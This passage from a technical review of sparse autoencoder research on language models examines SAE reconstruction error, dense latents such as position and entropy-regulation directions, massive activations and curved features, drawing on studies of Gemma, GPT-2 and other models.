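On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, this prediction was accurate for all pairs of SAEs with an L0 of about 60, though less so for pairs that differed more in width. Larger SAEs mostly have high errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, but those errors are somewhat smaller. This is evidence against one simple form of the noise explanation, in which the noise has a fixed variance. In a space with thousands of dimensions, such noise has almost the same squared length on every token, so it could not make some tokens consistently harder to reconstruct than others.

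### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues call *Bx* + *c* the linear error and the rest of *e* the nonlinear error. They measure the nonlinear error as a share of the activations' variance:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x} - (Bx + c)\|^2}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

For example, if an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and the regression explains half of its error, the nonlinear FVU is 0.15. A wider SAE with an FVU of 0.20 has the same nonlinear FVU if the regression explains a quarter of its error.

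They observed this pattern in the middle layers of both Gemma models. At a fixed L0, the nonlinear FVU was roughly constant from the narrowest SAEs to the widest, so widening the dictionary reduced only the linear error. On individual tokens, too, the nonlinear error mostly stayed the same size as the SAE grew. In the earlier and later layers they examined, the nonlinear FVU fell somewhat with width, but there were too few SAEs to be sure. The nonlinear FVU also fell as L0 increased.

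To interpret the split, Engels and colleagues assume that activations are a sparse sum of features plus a dense component, which could be noise, nonlinear features or anything else that does not fit in a small linear subspace. Suppose an SAE has learned approximate versions of the *m* most common features. In the notation of the assumed model, with a hat for what the SAE uses, its error is

$$e = \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{not sparse}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} (a_i f_i - \hat a_i \hat f_i)}_{\text{introduced by the SAE}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} a_i f_i}_{\text{not yet learned}}$$

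They propose that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, and that the SAE introduces most of the nonlinear error. This would explain why only the linear error shrinks as the dictionary grows.

They tested the proposal by treating the reconstructions from one Gemma Scope SAE as if they were activations, since their features are all known. They hid some latents to imitate unlearned features, added noise to the input to imitate the dense component, and added noise to the output to imitate introduced error. The method's estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and its estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. But the method failed on sums of random directions drawn from a set of 100,000 in 4,000 dimensions. Even with no added noise, the estimated nonlinear error changed with the number of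 hidden features when it should have stayed constant. The interpretation therefore depends on a language model's features being arranged like SAE latents.

Superposition is another reason to doubt that the split is clean. In the earlier example of two rare features on a single line, where *x* = *a*₁ − *a*₂, an SAE with one latent that recovers *a*₁ leaves the error −*a*₂, which is entirely an unlearned feature. But if *a*₁ and *a*₂ are independent and equally variable, the best linear function of *x* explains only half of the error's variance, so the other half counts as nonlinear. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates the introduced error if the unlearned features do not have a subspace of their own.

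However, the constant nonlinear FVU is evidence against unlearned features being the main explanation. A second latent in the example would remove both halves of the error, so if unlearned features caused much of the nonlinear error, that error should shrink as the dictionary grows and learns them.

### Tests of the nonlinear error

Engels and colleagues split the error left by a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents into linear and nonlinear parts, which were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on the linear error left about 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left about 59%. They then had Llama 3.1 70B write an explanation of each latent from examples of text on which it was active, and tested whether the model could use the explanation to predict the latent's activity on other text. Averaged over 1,000 latents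 from each SAE, latents from the linear error scored about five percentage points higher than those from the nonlinear error.

They also predicted the squared length of each part from the activation, as they had for the whole error. The nonlinear error's length was notably harder to predict than the linear error's, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. All these differences are in the expected direction, but the first two are small. An SAE could reconstruct nearly as much of the nonlinear error as of the linear error, so these tests do not show that only the linear error consists of sparse features.

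#### Is the encoder to blame?

Some of the error could come from the encoder, which has to choose the active latents and their values in a single step. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search procedure that starts with no active latents and repeatedly adds the one whose direction best matches the remaining error, adjusting the values of the chosen latents as it goes. They stopped it when it had used as many latents as the original encoder did on that token.

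Gradient pursuit reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear FVU almost unchanged. Engels and colleagues suspect that it mainly corrected easy linear errors, such as shrinkage.

This is good evidence that a better choice of latents from the existing dictionary would not remove the nonlinear error. The encoder could still be partly responsible, because the dictionary was trained with it and a better encoder might have led to a different dictionary. Gradient pursuit is also greedy, so it may not find the best code. It has the same limit on the number of latents, so it could not remove any error that this limit causes.

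#### Errors caused by selection

The sparsity limit could cause error even if the dictionary contained every feature. If 100 features are present on a token and the SAE can use only 60 latents, the weakest 40 go into the error. Whether a particular feature is among them depends on how strong the others are, so the error is not a linear function of *x*. This fits the finding that the nonlinear FVU falls when L0 increases but not when only the width does. If this explanation is right, the sparsity limit is too tight for the data.

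Li's experiments show how selecting latents creates error. Suppose two latents at right angles have scores of 1.00 and 0.99, and TopK keeps only the higher. If the activation moves by 0.02 towards the other latent, TopK switches to that one, and the reconstruction moves by about 1.4. Because the activation has hardly moved, the error must move almost as far in the opposite direction.

Li set one latent to zero in an SAE and observed the effect on the SAE at the next layer, using five public pairs of TopK SAEs for Pythia models. The set of active latents at the next layer changed in 74–89% of cases. At the median, the latents that switched on or off changed the reconstruction 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the activation changed, and the reconstruction error cancelled the excess. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose latents rise gradually from zero, the median ratio was only 0.045.

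The error in these TopK SAEs therefore depends partly on which latents the SAE selects, and is not fixed noise added to the features. Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latents also jump from zero to their thresholds, so they can cause the same kind of error.

The frequent switching is also weak evidence against sparsity. If each activation contained a few strong features and almost nothing else, the active latents would score well above the rest, and a small change would rarely alter the selection. But TopK selects the same number of latents on every token, so even when an activation is sparse, the cutoff can fall among latents with similar scores.

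#### Looking at earlier layers

An activation in the residual stream is the sum of the activation one layer earlier and the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in between. Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions of these three terms to predict the errors of the SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each reconstruction explained 4% to 14% of the variance in the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the variance in the total error.

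The layer 20 reconstruction explained 50% of the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues warn that this figure may be misleading, because they define the nonlinear error by subtracting that same reconstruction from the activation.

### Rare features, noise and interactions

The best evidence for unlearned features is the linear error, which shrinks as dictionaries grow. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this. It also split the error into linear and nonlinear parts, comparing Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The clinical SAEs had smaller errors, and a larger share of what remained was nonlinear. One would expect this if their latents represented medical features that a general-purpose SAE of the same size leaves out. The result is less informative about the nonlinear error, which the clinical SAEs did not remove.

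Noise is a plausible explanation for the linear error that would remain however wide the SAE. Sparse codes are very inefficient at describing noise that is equally strong in every direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that if the dictionary's directions are all at right angles, the share of such noise that a TopK code with *K* active latents can capture in *n* dimensions is at most on the order of

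$$\frac{K \log n}{n}$$

With *K* = 60 and *n* = 3,584, the size of Gemma 2 9B's activations, this is about 0.14, up to a constant factor. Nearly all of the noise would end up in the error. If the noise occupied directions that features rarely use, a linear function of *x* would predict it well, so the linear error can contain dense noise as well as rare features. A regression at a single width cannot distinguish between the two.

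Curved features could also contribute to the error, because latents with fixed directions can only approximate a curve. But Shi and colleagues note that more latents can approximate it more closely, so curvature alone does not imply an error that remains however many latents are added.

Features might also interact, so that the vector for two features together differs from the sum of their separate vectors. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested this on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, using a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents, 1,024 of them active. Claflin trained a second network to predict the SAE's error from its latents. The network adds a linear term to a term for pairs of latents, in which each latent *i* has a learned vector *v*ᵢ:

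$$\sum_i w_i z_i + \tfrac12\Big[\Big(\sum_i v_i z_i\Big)^2 - \sum_i (v_i z_i)^2\Big]$$

The squares apply to each coordinate separately. Expanding the first square and subtracting the second leaves one product, *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ, for each pair of different latents, so the pair term is zero unless at least two latents are active.

The added network reduced the error by 23%, but the linear term made up 95.5% of the correction and the pair term only 4.5%, which is weak support for interactions as a major source of error. We can probably learn little about the activations from the linear gain either. A linear correction to the same latents amounts to a different decoder, and a well-trained decoder should leave little room for improvement. In this comparison, however, the SAE could use only its 250 strongest latents, so the correction could compensate for the missing ones.

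Training the SAE and the added network together reduced the error by 41% compared with an SAE alone. The linear term again made up most of the added network, at 94% by average weight. Claflin reads these results as evidence that language models encode combinations of features separately from the features themselves. One such combination, of formality and emotion, had a non-additive effect on the model's outputs (*p* = 0.027). But Claflin chose the latent for this combination from 7,500 because it responded most strongly to the same two properties. Products of pairs are also only one possible form of interaction.

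### What the error costs the model

Researchers measure the effect of the error by replacing a language model's activations with their reconstructions and seeing how much the model's loss rises. They usually report the share of loss recovered, which compares this rise with the rise from erasing the activations. This can make an SAE look better than it is. Suppose a model's loss is 2 normally, 3 with the reconstructions and 12 with the activations set to zero. The SAE recovers 90% of the loss, but the model's loss is still 50% higher than normal. Shi and colleagues add that some researchers replace the activations with zeros and others with their mean, so their scores are not comparable.

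Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the SAE reconstructions at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each recovered loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear error may have recovered slightly more. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions about as much as its size suggests, even if the SAE itself introduces most of it.

The size of an error is not always a good guide to its effect. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 latents for the direction of highest variance at one site, although changing that direction had no effect on the model's output after the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two latents for that direction. They also describe a 2026 experiment on vectors for concepts such as countries or animals, in which one component contained only 6–7% of the variance. Swapping that component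 between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping everything else did so in 5%.

#### The dispute over random errors

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee reported that replacing a GPT-2 small activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's next-token probabilities, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, about 2 to 4.5 times as much as moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suggested that SAEs were missing important parts of the representation.

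The result depends on what counts as a random direction. Gurnee's random directions were isotropic, meaning that all were equally likely, but activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If the later layers of GPT-2 small responded to only 50 of its 768 dimensions, for example, an isotropic vector would have on average only 6.5% of its squared length in those dimensions. An SAE error that lay entirely within them would be far more harmful than a random vector of equal length, even if nothing else about it were unusual.

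Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that GPT-2 small is much less sensitive to isotropic directions than to random ones that match the mean and covariance of real activations. They did not test SAE errors. Their random directions were also flawed because each pointed from the original activation *x* towards a random point *r*, and moving along *r* − *x* removes part of *x* as well as adding something new.

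Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, showed that this removal increases the effect on the model. They used the difference between two other activations, *x*₁ − *x*₂, instead. If the linear representation hypothesis is true, the offset *b* cancels and, apart from any remainder, the difference is a mixture of feature directions:

$$x_1 - x_2 \approx \sum_i \big(a_i(x_1) - a_i(x_2)\big) f_i$$

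They took the two activations either from real text or from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. Their results, averaged over about two million tokens, confirmed that SAE errors are much more harmful than isotropic ones. But the harm from SAE errors was generally much closer to that of the new baselines, and at layer 6 the two were about equal for SAEs with a wide range of L0. At other layers the match varied considerably. Engels and colleagues wrote that Gurnee's effect disappears with a better baseline, which goes further than what Lee and Heimersheim found.

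SAE errors therefore seem to be about as harmful as a random mixture of the directions in which activations usually vary. This is consistent with the errors containing unlearned features. But the experiment can't show whether the errors are sparse or dense, because Gaussian vectors, which have no sparse features, affected the model almost as much as differences between real activations did.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that activations assembled from SAE latents lack the plateaus on which real activations sit, where small changes hardly affect the output. Matching the covariance does not remove this difference, which persisted even when the synthetic activations reproduced some of the statistics and geometry of real latents. A list of active latents therefore leaves out something that affects GPT-2's output, though the experiment does not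 identify what.

Claflin repeated Gurnee's comparison on OpenLLaMA-3B and found that SAE errors were 2.99 times as harmful as random ones, or 2.1 times after the correction from the added network. Claflin used the same kind of random errors as Gurnee, so the result extends the original finding to another model but doesn't settle the dispute about baselines. All of these studies of the error used language models from 2024 or earlier, and larger, more recent models might give different results.

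#### What the error contains on one task

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* tests whether the error contains information that a language model needs. The task is to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb must agree with "girls". The experiment ran on Gemma 2 2B and included only sentences on which the model clearly preferred the correct form.

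The researchers replaced the errors at the last token with their average over all the sentences, in every layer of the residual stream except the last two. The score fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the performance of the full model and 0 is its performance with everything averaged. They then restored about 25 latents in layers 18 and 19 to their original values while leaving the errors averaged, and the score rose to about 0.8.

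One explanation is that the errors in earlier layers contain information about the subject that later layers turn into features the SAE can represent. Another is that averaging the errors creates unnatural activations, which the later layers fail to process. A further experiment favours the first explanation. When the researchers inserted errors from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number (singular instead of plural), the model shifted towards the other verb form, so at least some of the error differs between singular and plural subjects in a way that the model uses. The experiment did not separate linear from nonlinear error, so this information could come from features that a larger dictionary would learn or from something that no dictionary of single directions would capture.

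## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

SAEs also depart from sparsity in the part of the activations that they reconstruct. In an SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 60, the average latent is active on 0.4% of tokens. But trained SAEs contain some "dense latents", which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens.

Dense latents are a problem because much of the case for SAEs depends on features being rare. Superposition causes little interference when features seldom occur together, but two independent features that are each present on 40% of tokens occur together on 16% of them. Sparsity also helps an SAE find the right directions, because the L0 rises when its directions are rotated away from rare features. If two features are present on every token, however, the L0 is 2 whether or not the directions match them.

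In 2024 Gao and colleagues noticed pairs of dense latents with opposite directions, and guessed that the optimiser had failed to find a better solution. If dense latents are an artefact of training, better training should remove them, and some researchers have added penalties to the SAE loss for that purpose. But language models may instead represent some variables on a large share of tokens, in which case such a penalty removes latents that track real variables. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* offered evidence for real dense signals, including that dense latents line up with the directions in which activations vary most. In the main study, *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) count a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

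### Training without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model's last layer, and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They removed each activation's component in that subspace and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by the same number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, trained on a billion tokens.

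The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the original SAE and the control SAE learned many. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps, and longer training did not reduce it.

If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, new ones should have appeared in the remaining directions. None did, which shows that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but not that the language model uses these directions as dense variables. The control removed as many latents as the main experiment but probably much less variance, because latents that are active on many tokens tend to account for more variance. A training fault that occurs only in high-variance directions would therefore give the same result.

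### Opposed pairs

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues compared each latent *i* with every other latent *j*, using both the encoder and the decoder directions:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos\!\big(w^{\text{enc}}_i, w^{\text{enc}}_j\big)\cdot\cos\!\big(w^{\text{dec}}_i, w^{\text{dec}}_j\big)$$

If two latents' encoder directions have a cosine similarity of −0.95 and their decoder directions have one of −0.98, the score is 0.93. Two nearly identical latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked that high scores occurred only when both similarities were close to −1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The score rose with density in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, in GPT-2 and Gemma 2, and at several layers.

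This pattern can arise because latents cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two of them for a variable that can take either sign, even if optimisation succeeds. When the variable is 2, one latent is active at 2, and when it is −3, the other is active at 3. If the variable is positive on half of the tokens and negative on the other half, each latent has a density of 50%.

The small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* put pairs of rare features in opposite directions on a single line, so opposite directions alone are not evidence against sparsity. But when the features are rare, both latents are off on most tokens. If two opposed latents are each active on 40% of tokens, only about 20% of tokens have neither, and the pair is more naturally described as one dense variable than as two sparse features.

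### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues then looked for the variables behind these latents, using the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They defined six classes, each with an automatic test:

| Class | Test | Cutoff | Mainly found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with the distance from the last full stop, last newline or start of the text | 0.4 either way | Early layers; all layers for position in the text |
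| Meaningful words | How well a word's part of speech predicts whether the latent is active (AUC) | 0.75 | Early layers |
| Context binding | Share of changes under steering that go in the intended direction | 0.75 | Middle layers |
| Entropy regulation | Share of the encoder direction in the ten directions that affect token scores least | 0.2 | Last layers |
| Initial letters | Share of the 100 tokens most promoted or suppressed that begin with the same character | 90% | Final layer |
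| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | 0.75 | Most layers |

They chose the cutoffs themselves, and a few latents passed more than one test.

**Position.** Every token has a position, and a language model needs to track how far into a sentence it is to predict a full stop. Sun and colleagues measured correlations between latent activations and position on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens. One latent in layer 5 responds to the beginnings of paragraphs. It did not respond to extra newlines that the researchers inserted for formatting, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. Latents for sentences and for paragraphs were hard to tell apart because full stops and newlines tend to occur together. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of these latents may combine the two variables, as one would expect if sparsity does little to determine the directions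 of dense latents.

**Parts of speech.** Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs make up a large share of any text, so a variable that marks them will be dense. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents track these categories, using about 200,000 grammatically labeled tokens. Single categories such as verbs predicted the latents poorly, but grouping all four as "meaningful words" gave an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) for many dense latents in early layers. In layer 2, for example, one latent is active on meaningful words, and its opposed partner is active on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". This only roughly fits the grouping, which counts proper nouns as meaningful.

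Some latents in the middle layers show context binding, meaning they stay active over long stretches of text but on different subjects in different texts. In one text, latent 7541 of layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposed partner on the search for a buyer. In another, latent 7541 was active on healthcare, and its partner on a press conference.

To test whether such a pair affects what the model writes, the researchers gave Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent was active. The model then continued the passage without steering, with steering towards one latent, and with steering towards the other. To steer, they removed the activation's component in the plane of the two latents' directions and added the chosen direction at twice its earlier strength in that passage. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged which latent's phrases, if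 either, each continuation resembled.

The score is the share of changed verdicts that moved in the intended direction. It reached 81.5% for one pair in layer 13. For the casino pair, Gemini labeled 4% of cases unclear when it used phrases from the same passage and 71% when it used phrases from other passages.

Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction works as a register that stores the currently active subject. They could not rule out that it represents an abstract property that is hard to put into words. If it is a register, the same direction means different things on different inputs, so no single label for the latent would be correct.

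**Entropy regulation.** At the end of a language model, the activation is rescaled by its length and then multiplied by the unembedding matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score. Some directions have almost no direct effect on these scores but still add to the activation's length. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and only the first number directly affects the scores. The length is 5, so rescaling turns the 3 into 0.6, up to a constant factor. Without the 4, it would turn the 3 into 1, which would spread the scores further apart and make the model more confident. A model can therefore adjust its confidence by writing to one of these directions.

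At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents passed the test for this class, but three-quarters of them were dense, and those made up 40% of the layer's dense latents. The activity of one opposed pair correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. Erasing the pair lowered the entropy, but much less when the researchers kept the rescaling factor fixed. This is the best causal evidence for any of the classes, but it applies to only some of the latents in this one, since others had hardly any effect on entropy.

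**Initial letters.** Some latents in the final layer raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. One for R is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Only 21 of the 114 latents of this kind at layer 25 are dense. One that isn't dense, for tokens beginning with "br", is active on 0.6% of tokens.

**Principal components.** The first principal component (PC1) is the direction in which activations vary most. At many layers, one pair of dense latents with opposing directions reconstructs most of PC1. These pairs had no obvious meaning. At layer 12, changing the SAE's width or L0 neither removed the PC1 latents nor added many more. Other dense latents lay mostly outside the space spanned by the top five components, so an SAE does not learn dense latents merely to cover the directions of greatest variance.

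The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and a badly chosen L0 might produce others. The evidence therefore supports the title's claim, that dense latents are features, for only a minority of them.

### How dense latents change across layers

The share of dense latents was stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rose in the last two layers. In the first five layers, the number of latents with densities slightly above 5% or 10% peaked temporarily. Most of these latents were related to parts of speech.

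Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces spanned at different layers by the densest latents, those active on more than 20% of tokens. Layers 0 to 4 share one subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both. Each layer has its own SAE, so the subspace shared by layers 10 to 22 cannot be an accident of one training run.

For comparison, they took 100 random non-dense latents from each layer, and the resulting subspaces barely overlapped. This does not show that dense directions are more stable than sparse ones, because with about 16,000 latents per layer, two random samples of 100 would rarely include the same feature even if every sparse feature persisted from layer to layer.

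### A dense path beside the SAE

If a few dense variables exist alongside many sparse ones, an SAE might do better with a separate path for them. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, added one to two kinds of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} + U V^{\top} x$$

*U* and *V* have 24 columns each, so *V*<sup>⊤</sup>*x* is a list of 24 numbers, positive or negative, which *U* turns back into a vector. This linear path can be active on every token. Adding it reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same sparsity, SAEs with this path also did better at identifying known concepts from a few latents and at removing one concept without disturbing others.

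The reduction is expected if most dense latents lie in a small subspace. When an SAE limits the number of active latents, training strongly favors moving anything dense onto a path without that limit, because an opposed pair can use up one latent on almost every token. Training would favor this whether or not the variables are dense in the language model itself, so the reduction does not settle that question.

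Deng and colleagues also found that removing the component on the dense path multiplied the language model's loss by 7.5. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span nearly the same subspace, multiplied it by only 2.8, so a small difference in direction can have a large effect on the loss.

Guessing uniformly among Gemma 2's 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5. Gemma 2 2B's loss on ordinary text is above 1.7, so a 7.5-fold rise makes it worse than uniform guessing. The intervention must therefore make the model confidently wrong, which suggests that it disrupts the later layers in general, as well as removing information from them.

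A classifier could identify the subject of an exam question from the activations 98.7% of the time, but removing the dense component reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing the 2,048 sparse latents most closely related to the subjects hardly changed it. Removing the 787 sparse latents that lined up best with the dense component multiplied the loss by only 2.9. Deng and colleagues conclude that sparse dictionaries represent this component redundantly, across a great many latents.

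Their component consists mainly of the top principal components and a few coordinates with unusually large values. This seems to conflict with the finding that most dense latents have little of their length in the top five principal components, but these latents could lie largely in components 6 to 24.

### Massive activations

Some of those unusually large values are extreme enough to distort SAE training. In many language models, the early layers produce very large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first token. These massive activations make attention heads attend to those tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied their effects by training TopK SAEs (*k* = 64) on the middle layers of ten language models, using different random seeds for each. In these layers, PC1 alone contained 70–99.9% of the variance.

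#### An arbitrary set of latents

A TopK SAE can reconstruct a single direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and the activation is (12, 0). One latent pointing along PC1 could reconstruct it with a value of 12. Two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) could do so as well, with a value of 10 each:

$$10\,(0.6,\,0.8) + 10\,(0.6,\,-0.8) = (12,\,0)$$

The components outside PC1 cancel. In a space with more dimensions, any direction orthogonal to PC1 can serve as the second coordinate. TopK does not favor the single latent when k allows more active latents than needed, so each training run can end with a different set of latents.

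Delisle and Tan found such sets in all ten models, with 38 to 106 partly aligned latents each. These latents almost never had a match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in another run, but the rare latents that pointed almost entirely along PC1 recurred in every run.

Researchers often rank latents by how much the model's loss rises when they set each one to zero, and this makes the partly aligned latents look far more important than they are. In the example, removing one latent leaves (6, −8), which has a large value in a coordinate where the activation was zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 highest-ranked latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each latent's contribution that lay outside PC1, they reproduced 88–100% of the rise in loss in four models.

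An L1 penalty discourages the arbitrary sets, because the values of the two latents in the example add up to 20, while the single latent has a value of 12. Adding the penalty to the TopK loss for GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. So two priors that fit the data about equally well led to different dictionaries. Sun and colleagues' retraining experiment could not rule out this kind of training fault in a high-variance direction.

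#### A flattering error score

Massive activations also make the reconstruction error look small. If PC1 contains a share *w* of the variance, then

$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{outside}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the reported FVU is close to (1 − *w*) times the FVU outside PC1. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE that explains 99.96% of the total variance leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The last column of the table shows how many of the 64 active latents have at least 1% of their squared length along PC1, on tokens without extreme values:

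| Language model | Variance in PC1 | Total FVU | FVU outside PC1 | PC1-aligned latents active on ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.14 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.33 | 26.9 |

This problem is worse in some public SAEs than in others. The FVU outside PC1 was typically about twice the total FVU in Gemma Scope 2, but almost equal to it in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.

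Delisle and Tan's remedy is to subtract the PC1 component from the activations, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction. This is a one-dimensional version of Deng and colleagues' dense path, with the direction chosen before training. In the models whose important latents had been least reproducible, it raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models, so most of that error has some other cause. Even with PC1 removed, only 44–68% of latents across the whole dictionary had a match.

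#### How much density they explain

The counts of active latents give a rough estimate of how dense the PC1-aligned latents are. In GPT-2, which has about 67 of them, they make up nearly all of the 64 active latents on the 1.4% of tokens with extreme values, but only about three on other tokens. The average one is therefore active on 5–6% of tokens. The average for Pythia-1.4B is 4–5%, so most PC1-aligned latents in these two models would not count as dense. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 27 of about 106 PC1-aligned latents are active on an ordinary token, which gives an average density of about a quarter. Massive activations and the direction they dominate could therefore account for many dense latents in Qwen, but for few in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B.

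Extreme activation values probably explain little of what Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. Gemma is the mildest case in Delisle and Tan's study, and its most important latents were already reproducible. Gemma Scope also leaves out the special tokens where the extreme values are concentrated. Without those tokens, the share of variance along the first principal component (PC1) in Gemma 2 2B falls from 77% to 15%. However, Delisle and Tan found two latents in their Gemma 2 2B SAEs that pointed almost entirely along PC1. These may be an opposed pair like the ones Sun and colleagues described.

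PC1 also cannot explain why Gemma 2 2B depends so much on Deng and colleagues' component. Replacing the PC1 component at layer 13 with its average raised Gemma's loss only from 3.00 to 3.19, while the same intervention on Qwen-2.5-7B raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44.

### A small dense part, or the edge of a denser code

These results fit a modestly corrected model in which activations consist of a few dense variables plus a sparse sum. The dense part seems small. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the 21 dense letter latents made up 20% of all dense latents, so the layer has about 105, or 0.6% of the dictionary. If many are in opposed pairs, they span between 50 and 100 of the 2,304 dimensions. One would also expect a language model to need position, confidence and part of speech on most tokens.

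Dense latents are, however, a sizeable share of the active latents. If 105 latents are each active on more than 10% of tokens, an average token has more than ten of them active. The Gemma Scope SAEs that Delisle and Tan measured on Gemma 2 2B had an L0 of between 38 and 121, so somewhere between a tenth and a quarter of the active latents in such an SAE would be dense, or more.

The 10% threshold is also a convention. The dense letter latents fire on 11–16% of tokens, while the more specific ones fall among the sparse latents. Sun and colleagues' retraining experiment is more informative than any threshold. They removed the dense variables and trained a new SAE, which learned almost no new dense latents even though it had room for them. If the removed variables had only been the strongest of many, the next strongest should have appeared.

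But an SAE reveals a dense variable only if that variable stands out. Suppose the remaining activations followed a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction, and every direction carried information on every token. The latents of an SAE with 16,384 latents and *k* = 64 would still fire on only 0.4% of tokens on average, and by symmetry no latent should fire much more often than the rest. The retraining experiment is therefore evidence against a second set of prominent dense variables, but not against a dense code that spreads its variance evenly.

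Deng and colleagues show that sparse latents can contain dense information. Removing 787 sparse latents aligned with their 24-dimensional component did much less damage than removing the component itself. That component lies in the directions of greatest variance, where dense variables are easiest to find. In the other 2,280 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE could divide a dense variable of ordinary size among many sparse latents in the same way, and counting dense latents would not reveal it.

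## Features that are multidimensional or curved

An SAE can split a single variable among many latents even if the variable is rare. It has to do this whenever the variable's values do not lie along one direction, because each latent has only one direction. Discussions of such variables often conflate three claims that contradict different assumptions behind SAEs.

One claim is that a feature can span several dimensions. This contradicts the assumption that each feature has one direction, but sometimes the disagreement is only about what to call a feature. If a language model represents a place by its latitude along one direction and its longitude along another, and the two are independent, then separate latents for latitude and longitude describe the location completely.

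Another claim is that a feature's values can lie on a curve. For example, the day of the week might be an angle *θ* on a circle, with coordinates cos *θ* and sin *θ*. The squares of the coordinates always add up to 1, so the coordinates are dependent, whereas the SAE's factorized prior treats them as independent. Neither coordinate measures how strongly the feature is present, because a coordinate can be 0 for a particular day even when the feature is fully present. The circle can still add to other features in the ordinary way.

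The most radical claim is that some features cannot be detected by any linear readout. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, which a threshold can turn into a yes or a no. An SAE's encoder consists of such readouts. If activations are sparse sums of nearly perpendicular directions, a linear readout can detect any feature, apart from some interference. A feature that no linear readout can detect would therefore contradict the assumption that the activation *x* is such a sum.

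### Covering a circle with latents

Suppose a feature's values are spread evenly over a circle of radius 1, in a plane that no other feature uses. Four latents pointing along (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. For example, the point at 30 degrees is about (0.87, 0.5), so the first latent has activation 0.87 and the second 0.5.

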